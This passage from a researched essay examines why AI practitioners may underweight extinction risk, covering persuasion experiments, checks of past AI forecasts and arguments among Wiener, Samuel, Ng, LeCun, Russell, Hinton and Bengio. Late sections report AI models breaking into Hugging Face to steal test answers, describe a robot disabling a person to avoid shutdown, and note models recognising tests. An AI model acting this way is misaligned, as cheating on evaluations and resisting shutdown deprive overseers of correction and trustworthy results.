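- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the comparison.

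The reading took less than five minutes, and 87 people continued past it. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was not statistically significant, and the four texts had similar effects. Readers found Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing.

With about 22 people per text, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Before the reading, answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Comparing two groups of 22 would therefore reliably detect only differences of about one point or more, the distance from "neutral" to "agree". Comparing each person's answers before and after the reading is more sensitive, but people who have just rated a statement may repeat their rating to be consistent.

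Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The experiment gives this little support, since a text that supplied the missing ideas should then have reduced scepticism at least slightly more than an unrelated article. Some readers had their own objections. One called a text "the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another complained that it extrapolated from a graph, and pointed out that by the same reasoning transistors would eventually become smaller than physics allows.

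A text that suited practitioners better might have had more effect. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates asked machine learning researchers how much they liked each reading, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* ranked first, followed by a talk by Gates and an essay by Sam Bowman, a language researcher, about why colleagues in that field should take safety concerns seriously. Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", the favourite among Field's four texts, ranked below all three. Researchers generally preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers to philosophical material.

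These ratings show which posts practitioners will read without irritation, but not whether the posts change their minds. Someone who already agrees with an essay will probably rate it highly. Still, the highest-rated posts defend thought experiments, which suggests that who writes a post and how they write it matter as well as the argument.

### An hour's talk at Harvard

A longer presentation to a different kind of audience in March 2026 had a clearer effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares answers from 89 people before and after a talk by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Respondents' average estimate of the probability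 of extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

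The newcomers moved most, as one would expect if hearing the arguments for the first time raises concern. People chose from seven ranges of probability, and the newcomers' average rise was equivalent to about nine of the 15 moving up one range. None of the ten self-described experts moved up. They may have heard the arguments before, or may have found Kestin's counterarguments more persuasive, but only two changed their answer at all.

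The study had no control group, and Soares is one of its two authors. Attendees answered the same questions twice in one evening, the second time just after hearing a speaker argue for high estimates, so some may have given the answers the organisers seemed to want. The survey was anonymous, which makes this less likely. Nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted a month. Gates's follow-up to the 2022 interviews did look for lasting effects, but it had no control group either.

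Newcomers and experts in the Harvard audience had given similar estimates before the talk. This is weak evidence that earlier thought makes no difference, because newcomers who weren't worried probably didn't come to hear about a book with that title. Their absence could have hidden a real correlation between earlier thought and higher estimates, just as the safety researchers in Field's sample could have created one.

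### Long arguments between sceptics and the concerned

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run much longer tests. In 2022 it held a tournament for specialists in various threats to humanity and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records of predicting world events. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. At the end, the median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

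The blogger Scott Alexander objected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a few months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough time to absorb them. His objection is close to the incremental explanation, but it concerns forecasters. The institute designed its next project partly to test it.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The sceptics started by reading a long series of essays on why this century may be the most important in history. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Most of the sceptics also attended three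 question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined this narrowly, as extinction or a collapse that keeps humanity below a million people, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A permanent loss of control that left billions of people alive and the economy running would not count. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

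Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to events outside the project: governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Five sceptics raised their estimates, not counting a change due to a typing error, and four lowered theirs. Over eight weeks of argument, the ratio between the two groups' medians fell from 250 to about 170.

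The sceptics' median probability that AI would exceed people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 was 90 percent, slightly above the concerned group's 88, so their calm did not come from doubting that powerful AI was coming. They had considered what would happen if AI research succeeded, and thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing every last person would be hard even for a very capable AI, and that society would respond to the danger. The median sceptic expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, compared with 2045 for the median concerned participant.

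The groups also differed over what counts as evidence. Concerned participants gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics mostly doubted that such arguments help with forecasting. The sceptics were more willing to change their estimates if an evaluator found that a real system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This fits Steinhardt's account of engineers and supports the idea that a third trait explains some of the link between reading about AI risk and worrying about it. It also suggests why a practitioner might consider an essay carefully and still be unmoved.

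Little of this applies directly to practitioners. Most of the sceptics were professional forecasters, and all had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 percent in a tournament where they had already discussed it. Anyone easily persuaded might have raised their estimate during that discussion and so not counted as a sceptic. An engineer who does incremental work and has never considered the risk could be much easier to persuade.

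Long arguments between committed opponents may also be a weak way to change minds on any subject. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports what scholars thought after working with an academic opponent to settle a disagreement. About 34 percent described some change of belief, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent gave complicated answers, for example that each theory had evolved a bit. Few abandoned their original theory, so Rosenberg and colleagues' participants may not have been unusually stubborn.

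### Whether five minutes is a fair test

If practitioners lack only an argument they have never met, a short text could be enough to change their opinion, since people can revise an estimate in a minute when they learn a relevant fact. But the incremental explanation is about a habit, and readers can apply that habit to whatever they read. The leaf engineer might finish Russell's essay, decide that somebody would notice a badly specified objective before the next release, and go back to correcting labels. Because every reader gets the same text, it can't be adapted to answer that objection.

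A conversation can address a person's own reasons, and there is some evidence from another subject that this matters. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that offered evidence tailored to their reasons. Their belief fell substantially, and the effect lasted. But a chatbot can use records to refute a claim about a past event, and there are no records of what advanced AI will do, so an engineer and an interviewer can agree on every available fact and still disagree about what will happen.

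The sceptics studied by Rosenberg and colleagues spent about two working weeks on the subject. Defenders of the incremental explanation can reply that these were the wrong people to test it on, since most of them had never spent years raising a benchmark score. That is a better reply than saying the reading was too short, because if defenders keep saying that, no result could ever count against their explanation.

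A fairer experiment would randomly assign practitioners to discuss either advanced AI or another subject, such as AI and copyright, for an hour a week over several months. The organisers would ask for estimates before the sessions, just after them and six months later. To reliably detect a difference of a quarter of a point on Field's scale, they would need about 360 people in each group, or somewhat fewer if they used each person's earlier answers. They should include both people who compete on benchmarks and people who don't, because if the explanation is right, the estimates of those who compete should change more.

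The discussions would have to include calm arguments, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's, as well as alarming ones. Otherwise, the experiment would mainly test whether one-sided material is persuasive, and a rise in concern would be weak evidence about the effect of neglecting the risk. A simpler version could avoid supplying arguments. The organisers would ask half the practitioners, chosen at random, to spend ten minutes writing down what would happen if AI research achieved its aim, and the other half to write about their current project. Everyone would then estimate the risk, and a difference between the groups too large to be chance would have to come from what they had just been thinking about.

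## How researchers' forecasts compared with events

If practitioners are misled by expecting every gain to be small and hard-won, they should have forecast slower progress than actually occurred. Surveys since 2016 have asked researchers when they expect particular advances in AI, and some of the predicted dates have passed, so those forecasts can now be checked.

### Every task and every job

The AI Impacts surveys asked most respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller random group had to say when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Grace and colleagues report the year by which each pooled forecast reached a 50 percent chance:

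| Survey | Every task | Every job | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do more or less every job. The group asked about tasks and the group asked about jobs should therefore have given similar dates, but in 2023 their dates were 69 years apart. By comparison, the "every task" date moved 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

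Other differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Before giving a date for all jobs, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs such as surgery may well lead people to choose a later date. Also, only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But these differences seem unlikely to add 69 years if most respondents already had a date in mind.

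Smaller changes in wording also affected the answers. People who were asked for probabilities by set years put such machines twice as far away as people who were asked to name the years. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the pattern suggests that many made up an answer on the spot. This supports the claim that practitioners seldom ask what would follow from success, but it doesn't show whether their dates were too early or too late.

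The published dates also depend on how the surveyors combined the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, and the surveyors fitted a curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls. Suppose one researcher is certain that the machines will arrive in 2035 and another is certain of 2135. Their average curve stays at 50 percent for a century, so a tiny change in method could move the 50 percent date by decades. Real answers are more spread out, which weakens this effect, but the difference between 2047 and, say, 2052 still means little.

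Grace and colleagues also estimated indirectly when AI would reach human-level performance. They asked researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need another 15 at the same speed. The median projection was 19 years, compared with 24 years for the direct question about tasks and 93 years for the question about jobs. The projections assumed constant progress, although 60 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field.

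Practitioners' accounts of gradual progress therefore implied earlier dates than those they gave when asked directly. The comparison is rough, because human-level performance in one area is a lower bar than machines that can do everything. But it suggests that seeing progress as a series of small steps makes people expect advanced AI late only if they don't add up the steps.

### Six milestones

Forecasts about narrower tasks are easier to check. The surveys called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The first four forecasts below are from 2016 and come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. Levermore (2023) judged their outcomes for the think tank Rethink Priorities. The last two come from the 2023 survey.

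| Milestone | Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | Met by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not met by February 2023 |
| Write simple, readable Python code from a specification and examples | 2016 | 2024 | Met by February 2023 |
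| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not met |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Met in September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Of the 39 tasks in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, researchers expected solving one of these problems to take AI the longest, at 27 years. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem just under three years after the survey.

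The milestone required AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans", and it is disputed whether OpenAI's agents did so. Live Science reported that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and a collaborator at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen the work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a valuable hint and their result might not strictly meet the definition, but the forecast of 2050 would still look far too late.

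Researchers also got the order wrong, expecting AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a problem of this kind. When respondents were asked to name one of the last jobs machines would take over, they most often named one in computing and mathematics (91 answers). This may be because they had thought most about the difficulties of their own work.

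Experts were still cautious less than a year before the solution. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. The median forecast was a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, and, according to a news summary by Bazir, 20 percent by 2030. Panellists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Those with low forecasts mostly did not mention it, or dismissed it as corporate talk. Discounting companies' claims about themselves is usually sensible, but here it made forecasts less accurate.

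Levermore's check of all 32 milestones from 2016 suggests that researchers did not generally expect slow progress, and one striking case can't show that they did. The researchers' probabilities implied that about nine milestones would be met by February 2023, and Levermore judged that ten had been.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. On average, they had the pace about right, since their score would have been worse if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to arrive 1.5 times as soon (0.29).

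The researchers were wrong about which abilities would come first. They had thought eight of the 32 milestones more likely than not to happen by that date. Four of those had happened, but folding laundry and three kinds of video game had not. Of the 24 they had thought less likely than not, six had happened, all involving language, code, speech or video. Levermore similarly concludes that AI had moved faster than expected in text and coding, and slower in games and robotics.

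These judgements are debatable. Levermore counted writing a high-school essay that would earn high marks and pass plagiarism detectors as unmet, although ChatGPT had been out for about two months. Some of the games, such as Angry Birds, may remain unbeaten only because no well-funded laboratory is interested in them. Levermore's own range for the number of milestones met was seven to 15. Even so, the count would need a large correction before the forecasts looked generally too pessimistic about progress. Later respondents gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared, which suggests that researchers themselves came to see the 2016 forecasts as too early.

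### The odds of an Olympiad gold medal

The 2022 forecasting tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, also included questions about near-term progress. Thirty-eight of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what actually happened in AI:

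| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The superforecasters and the domain experts both expected slower progress than occurred. The four outcomes all depended on the same improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones. It was still a big surprise, especially to the superforecasters, who gave the outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent from the domain experts.

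If incremental work on AI made people underestimate it, outsiders with good forecasting records should have done better than specialists, but they did much worse. More recently, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checked forecasts against 18 months of progress and found a similar order. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. Todd writes about preparing for AGI, which may have influenced his choice of forecasts, but he includes one of his own articles among those that underestimated progress.

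Specialists may simply tend to expect their own subject to advance quickly. In the same tournament, domain experts expected a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts were also less accurate about how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air. Specialists expected more progress than generalists did in both AI and climate technology, but their forecasts were closer to the truth only in AI. Across all the resolved questions, the groups were about equally accurate.

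Neither group's typical member beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the median of everyone's forecasts did no better. The algorithm did well partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. But in AI too, a practitioner could have forecast fairly well by extending the trend in past scores, without a theory about breakthroughs.

### Promises that came too early

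The field's early history supports practitioners who distrust bold forecasts. In 1955 McCarthy and three colleagues introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language. In 1957 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, about thirty years late. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

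The disappointment cost researchers funding. In 1966 a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and machine translation research lost most of its funding. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led the British government to cut support for AI at most universities. Researchers who built their careers in those years learned that a reputation for overpromising could get a department closed, and they passed the lesson on to their students. This may help explain why the academics Field interviewed still feared being taken for cranks.

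Famous predictions are a poor sample of researchers' views, since people repeat the boldest ones. When the British researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in 1972, few expected machines of human intelligence within ten years. Most answers ranged from 20 years to more than 50.

A more recent example is from 2016, when Hinton told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ and train radiologists. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), the AI Forecast Ledger's website that scores public predictions, marks this one as missed. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. Radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans to order and take responsibility for the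 results. Hinton is now among the researchers most worried about advanced AI, so worrying about where a technology is heading does not keep a researcher from misjudging how soon it will change a profession.

More engineers learned the same lesson from self-driving cars, which arrived later than predicted. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Elon Musk promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of the following year, but it did not. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. Much of the delay fits Karpathy's "march of nines", in which each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

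Researchers have recently been too optimistic mainly about hospitals, roads and machinery, where mistakes are dangerous and adoption is slow. They most underestimated progress in text, code and mathematics. Expecting software to come early and everything else late would have failed as a rule in the 1950s and 1960s, when chess, theorem-proving and translation all took decades longer than their proponents had promised.

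How badly the optimists have done also depends on how their forecasts are scored. By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions and counted only one as a success, the Olympiad gold medal. The misses included Amodei of Anthropic's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. The site selects the most prominent predictions and marks each as a hit or a miss at its deadline, so being six months late counts the same as being thirty years late. Todd instead asked how late such forecasts were, and suggests reading a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. An engineer who treats every missed deadline as proof of hype will end up much too sceptical of people whose predicted dates are usually a year too early.

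### A fast technology can be safe

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903. Wilbur had badly underestimated his own field, yet passenger flight still became one of the safest ways to travel. Similarly, researchers who were wrong about the date of the Navier–Stokes proof could still be right that AI will not cause a catastrophe.

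The tournament's organisers had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to judge whose views on existential risk to trust. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of long-term risks, but the correlations between accuracy and those estimates were all close to zero. Thirty-eight questions, many of them about energy or weapons, are a modest test of skill, and more will resolve in 2030. For now, the superforecasters' poor forecast about the Olympiad is little reason to dismiss their low estimates of extinction risk.

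In judging whether practitioners underweight the risk, errors about the speed of progress matter mainly for those who are calm because they expect to have plenty of time. Many of the people Field surveyed thought AGI was too distant to worry about, and they should reconsider if progress has been faster than they assumed. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project have less to reconsider, because they already expected very powerful AI this century. But they too relied partly on society having enough time to respond to the danger.

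### Forecasts made in 2026

Experts have since brought some of their expectations forward, but the middle of the range is still decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers collected from the same expert panel in April and May. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much as human labour.

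The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they did agree by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 percent chance of agreement this century by the 50 percent chance that it would then come by 2050 gives about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050.

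The panel's experts also expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI system would complete software tasks that take people up to 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success on METR's tests. While the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

By November, the best models succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about a working week. If the ratio between their task lengths at 50 and 80 percent success was the same as GPT-5's, they could do tasks of about seven hours 80 percent of the time, twice the forecast length. METR had changed its set of tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the panel again underestimated the pace of progress in software.

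Other forecasters expect advanced AI much sooner. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"; Lee, 2026) compares the panel with two of them. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected an "automated coder", a system able to take over the programming at an AI company, in 2028. That is a much lower bar than the panel's AGI, so some of the 22-year difference comes from the definitions. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts AGI in 2027. The report regularly grades its own forecasts, and rated two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But it doesn't define AGI, so anyone grading the 2027 forecast will first have to decide what it meant.

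## Individual researchers who did consider success

Survey answers and forecasts rarely include the reasoning behind them. But a few well-known researchers have argued in public about what would happen if AI succeeded, some of them for decades. Hinton and Bengio became worried, while others studied the arguments and did not. Many of the most worried people still build the kinds of systems they are worried about.

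### Arthur Samuel and Norbert Wiener

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers better than he did. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician known for his work on control and communication in animals and machines, used such programs as evidence for a warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play they could beat the people who had programmed them, and that they therefore "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

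Wiener feared that because a machine acts much faster than people can understand its plans, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He also expected machines to follow their instructions literally. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he realised he should have stopped it. A machine that learned strategy from war games could win on points and destroy the country it was meant to defend. Russell's argument about badly specified objectives is very similar.

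Samuel replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces the main passage. He wrote that a machine is not a genie. It has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction, only what people put into it comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. Samuel argued that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

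Samuel's own program shows the weakness of this argument. He gave it the rules for learning, but not the moves that beat him, which he could not have found himself. His "subsidiary intentions" are also what worry Russell. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from Russell's 2019 book, argues that an objective a machine can't achieve while switched off is enough to make it resist being switched off, even if it has no will to live. Russell wasn't responding to Samuel, but his argument applies to Samuel's claim.

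Samuel never changed his mind. In the abstract of Samuel (1962), *Artificial Intelligence*, he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981 an editor asked him to comment on an early paper by Wiener. In his drafts, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern "an almost paranoid obsession" and his fears largely unjustified. According to Samuel, Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he thought computers would always be much cruder than brains. Samuel acknowledged that much of this gap had since closed, but thought Wiener's calm conclusion still held.

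This was consistent with Samuel's argument that machines have no will and that better hardware would not give them one. But that argument also meant that hardly any progress in AI could have worried him. The two uneventful decades he cited were weak evidence against Wiener's warning, which was mostly about machines more capable than those of 1981.

Wiener blamed complacency on a failure to think. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, he said the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness", because the word "machine" stopped people from seeing what machines could and could not do. Samuel is a poor example of such laziness, because he read Wiener closely, disputed him in print and was still disputing him 21 years later.

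### Andrew Ng and overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team who was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He accepted that both could become serious problems, but nobody had yet set foot on Mars, and he saw no way to work productively on either.

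Russell replies that the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on how far away the problem is. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Suppose advanced AI is 30 years away. If making it safe takes 10 years, researchers can wait for 20, but if it takes 40, they are already late. Because nobody knows how long it will take, Russell thinks they should start now. He also calls the comparison with Mars misleading, since nobody is trying to move billions of people there, while companies and governments spend huge sums on making AI more capable. He says a better comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

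This is a good answer to the claim that the danger is far off, but a weaker one to the claim that early work would be unproductive. Astronomers know what an asteroid is, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what kind of system an advanced AI would be. Even some people who worry about advanced AI accept a version of Ng's point. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their safety would have been like "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models offer excellent insight into how AI goes wrong. If he is right, Ng's argument was reasonable for a while but no longer is.

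In 2023 Ng did find something to test. He gave GPT-4 a mock function for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people were the main cause of them. The model never used the function, however he worded the request, and chose options such as a climate change publicity campaign instead. The test supports his view that developers can make systems behave sensibly, at least systems like GPT-4, but it would be less informative about a model that recognised it as a test. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that models knowing they are being tested is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Ng was still calling AGI overhyped in 2025.

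### Yann LeCun and the coffee robot

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning. He argues that people want to dominate others because evolution gave them the drives of a social species, and that intelligence alone doesn't produce such drives. Russell quotes him as saying that AIs will not have destructive emotions "unless we build these emotions into them". Russell replies that whatever objective the designers build in will bring such drives with it, an answer that also applies to Samuel.

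The two of them argued about this on Facebook in 2019. Russell described a robot whose only reward is one point for delivering coffee. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a person nearby will switch it off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, it earns 0.99 points on average. If it can disable the person at no cost, it earns a full point, so a robot that maximises its points will disable the person even though nobody gave it an instinct for survival.

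LeCun replied that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that in the example a penalty of five points for harming anyone would be enough. He added that competent designers would also have a way to add new terms to the objective when the machine did something unforeseen, much as laws supplement people's instincts. Elsewhere he has compared AI safety to that of jet engines, which engineers could not have made safe before inventing them and which became reliable through years of careful refinement.

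Russell doubts that designers can write down everything they care about. For example, the penalised robot might lock the kitchen door instead, which harms nobody but keeps people away from the switch. On LeCun's view, designers would then add a penalty for locking doors. This is the argument from gradual progress again, and it works as long as people notice each fault in time and the machine doesn't stop them from correcting it.

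The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is some evidence on this dispute. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI's models broke into the company to steal the answers to a test they were taking. As far as anyone has reported, nobody gave them the aim of attacking another company. The break-in was a step towards a good score, as Russell's argument predicts. Amodei adds that some of the agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Those agents therefore seem to have lacked the self-preservation instinct that LeCun says machines need not have, yet they still caused harm.

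LeCun replies that he doesn't think language models are the right design. He favours systems that plan their actions to satisfy explicit objectives, with limits they cannot override. He left Meta around the end of 2025 to start AMI Labs, which is building AI that learns how the physical world works. Nobody has yet built a highly capable system of the kind he describes, so his claim that it would stay under control is untested.

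Russell sums up the debate by saying that sceptics have failed to explain why superintelligent AI will "necessarily remain under human control". Sceptics don't need to show that much. They can reasonably be calm if control is very likely, just as airline passengers are calm without proof that the wings will stay on. But Samuel, Ng and LeCun have had to rely on arguments about machines that did not yet exist, without the decades of crash statistics that passengers have.

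### What changed for Hinton and Bengio

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he used to think that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He had been trying to design computer hardware that used as little energy as the brain, and came to see that digital computers have a great advantage over brains. Thousands of identical copies of a model can each learn from different data and then pool the changes to their connections, while people have to explain what they know to each other one sentence at a time. Hinton was also struck that large language models stored far more facts than any person knows, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. He concluded that their method of learning might be better than ours.

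Hinton had already considered what would happen if AI research succeeded by 2015. That year, the *New Yorker* reported, he told the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had recently published a book on superintelligence, that he expected advanced AI no sooner than 2070 and was not hopeful about it. Hinton thought governments would use it to terrorise people, and he remarked that less intelligent things have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked why he did the research anyway, Hinton said that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

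Hinton had therefore considered success, expected it to go badly, and carried on for eight more years. In 2023 he mainly changed his estimate of how soon success would come. Digital models could already be copied exactly, but this mattered much more once they worked well, so their improvement probably drew his attention to it. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he called a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction a reasonable estimate.

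Bengio had also encountered the arguments early, and took part in the 2019 exchange between Russell and LeCun. He has written that after ChatGPT appeared, he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or centuries to 5–20 years, with 90 percent confidence. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make such a system controllable.

In August 2023 he published an essay about how hard it is for researchers to face these risks. He wrote that for most of his career he had ignored the possible harmful uses of his work, because it was academic and its results were so far from human abilities. He found it painful to think that he might have contributed to something very destructive. He thought people in that position naturally push the idea aside or look for comforting arguments, such as pointing to AI's benefits when the possible harms include extinction.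 In later talks he said that worrying about his young grandson's future had helped him overcome this resistance.

Bengio's essay describes the self-image explanation from personal experience and is some of the best testimony for motivated reasoning among AI researchers. But people who have changed their minds often look for a flaw in their earlier thinking, and may find one even if it didn't cause their earlier view. Bengio would probably have given less weight to the risk in 2019 even without emotional resistance, since he believed human-level AI was many decades away.

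Hinton and Bengio both seem to have paid closer attention to the risk only after seeing new evidence. Hearing Russell's argument in 2019 was not enough for Bengio, just as a short excerpt from Russell had little effect on the people Field surveyed. But LeCun saw the same models, had spent a similar career on the same methods and knew the arguments just as well, and he did not become alarmed. How researchers interpret new evidence seems to depend on what they already think AI is. LeCun saw ChatGPT as a product of the wrong design, while Hinton saw it as a sign that digital minds may learn better than people.

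### Jacob Coxon's resignation

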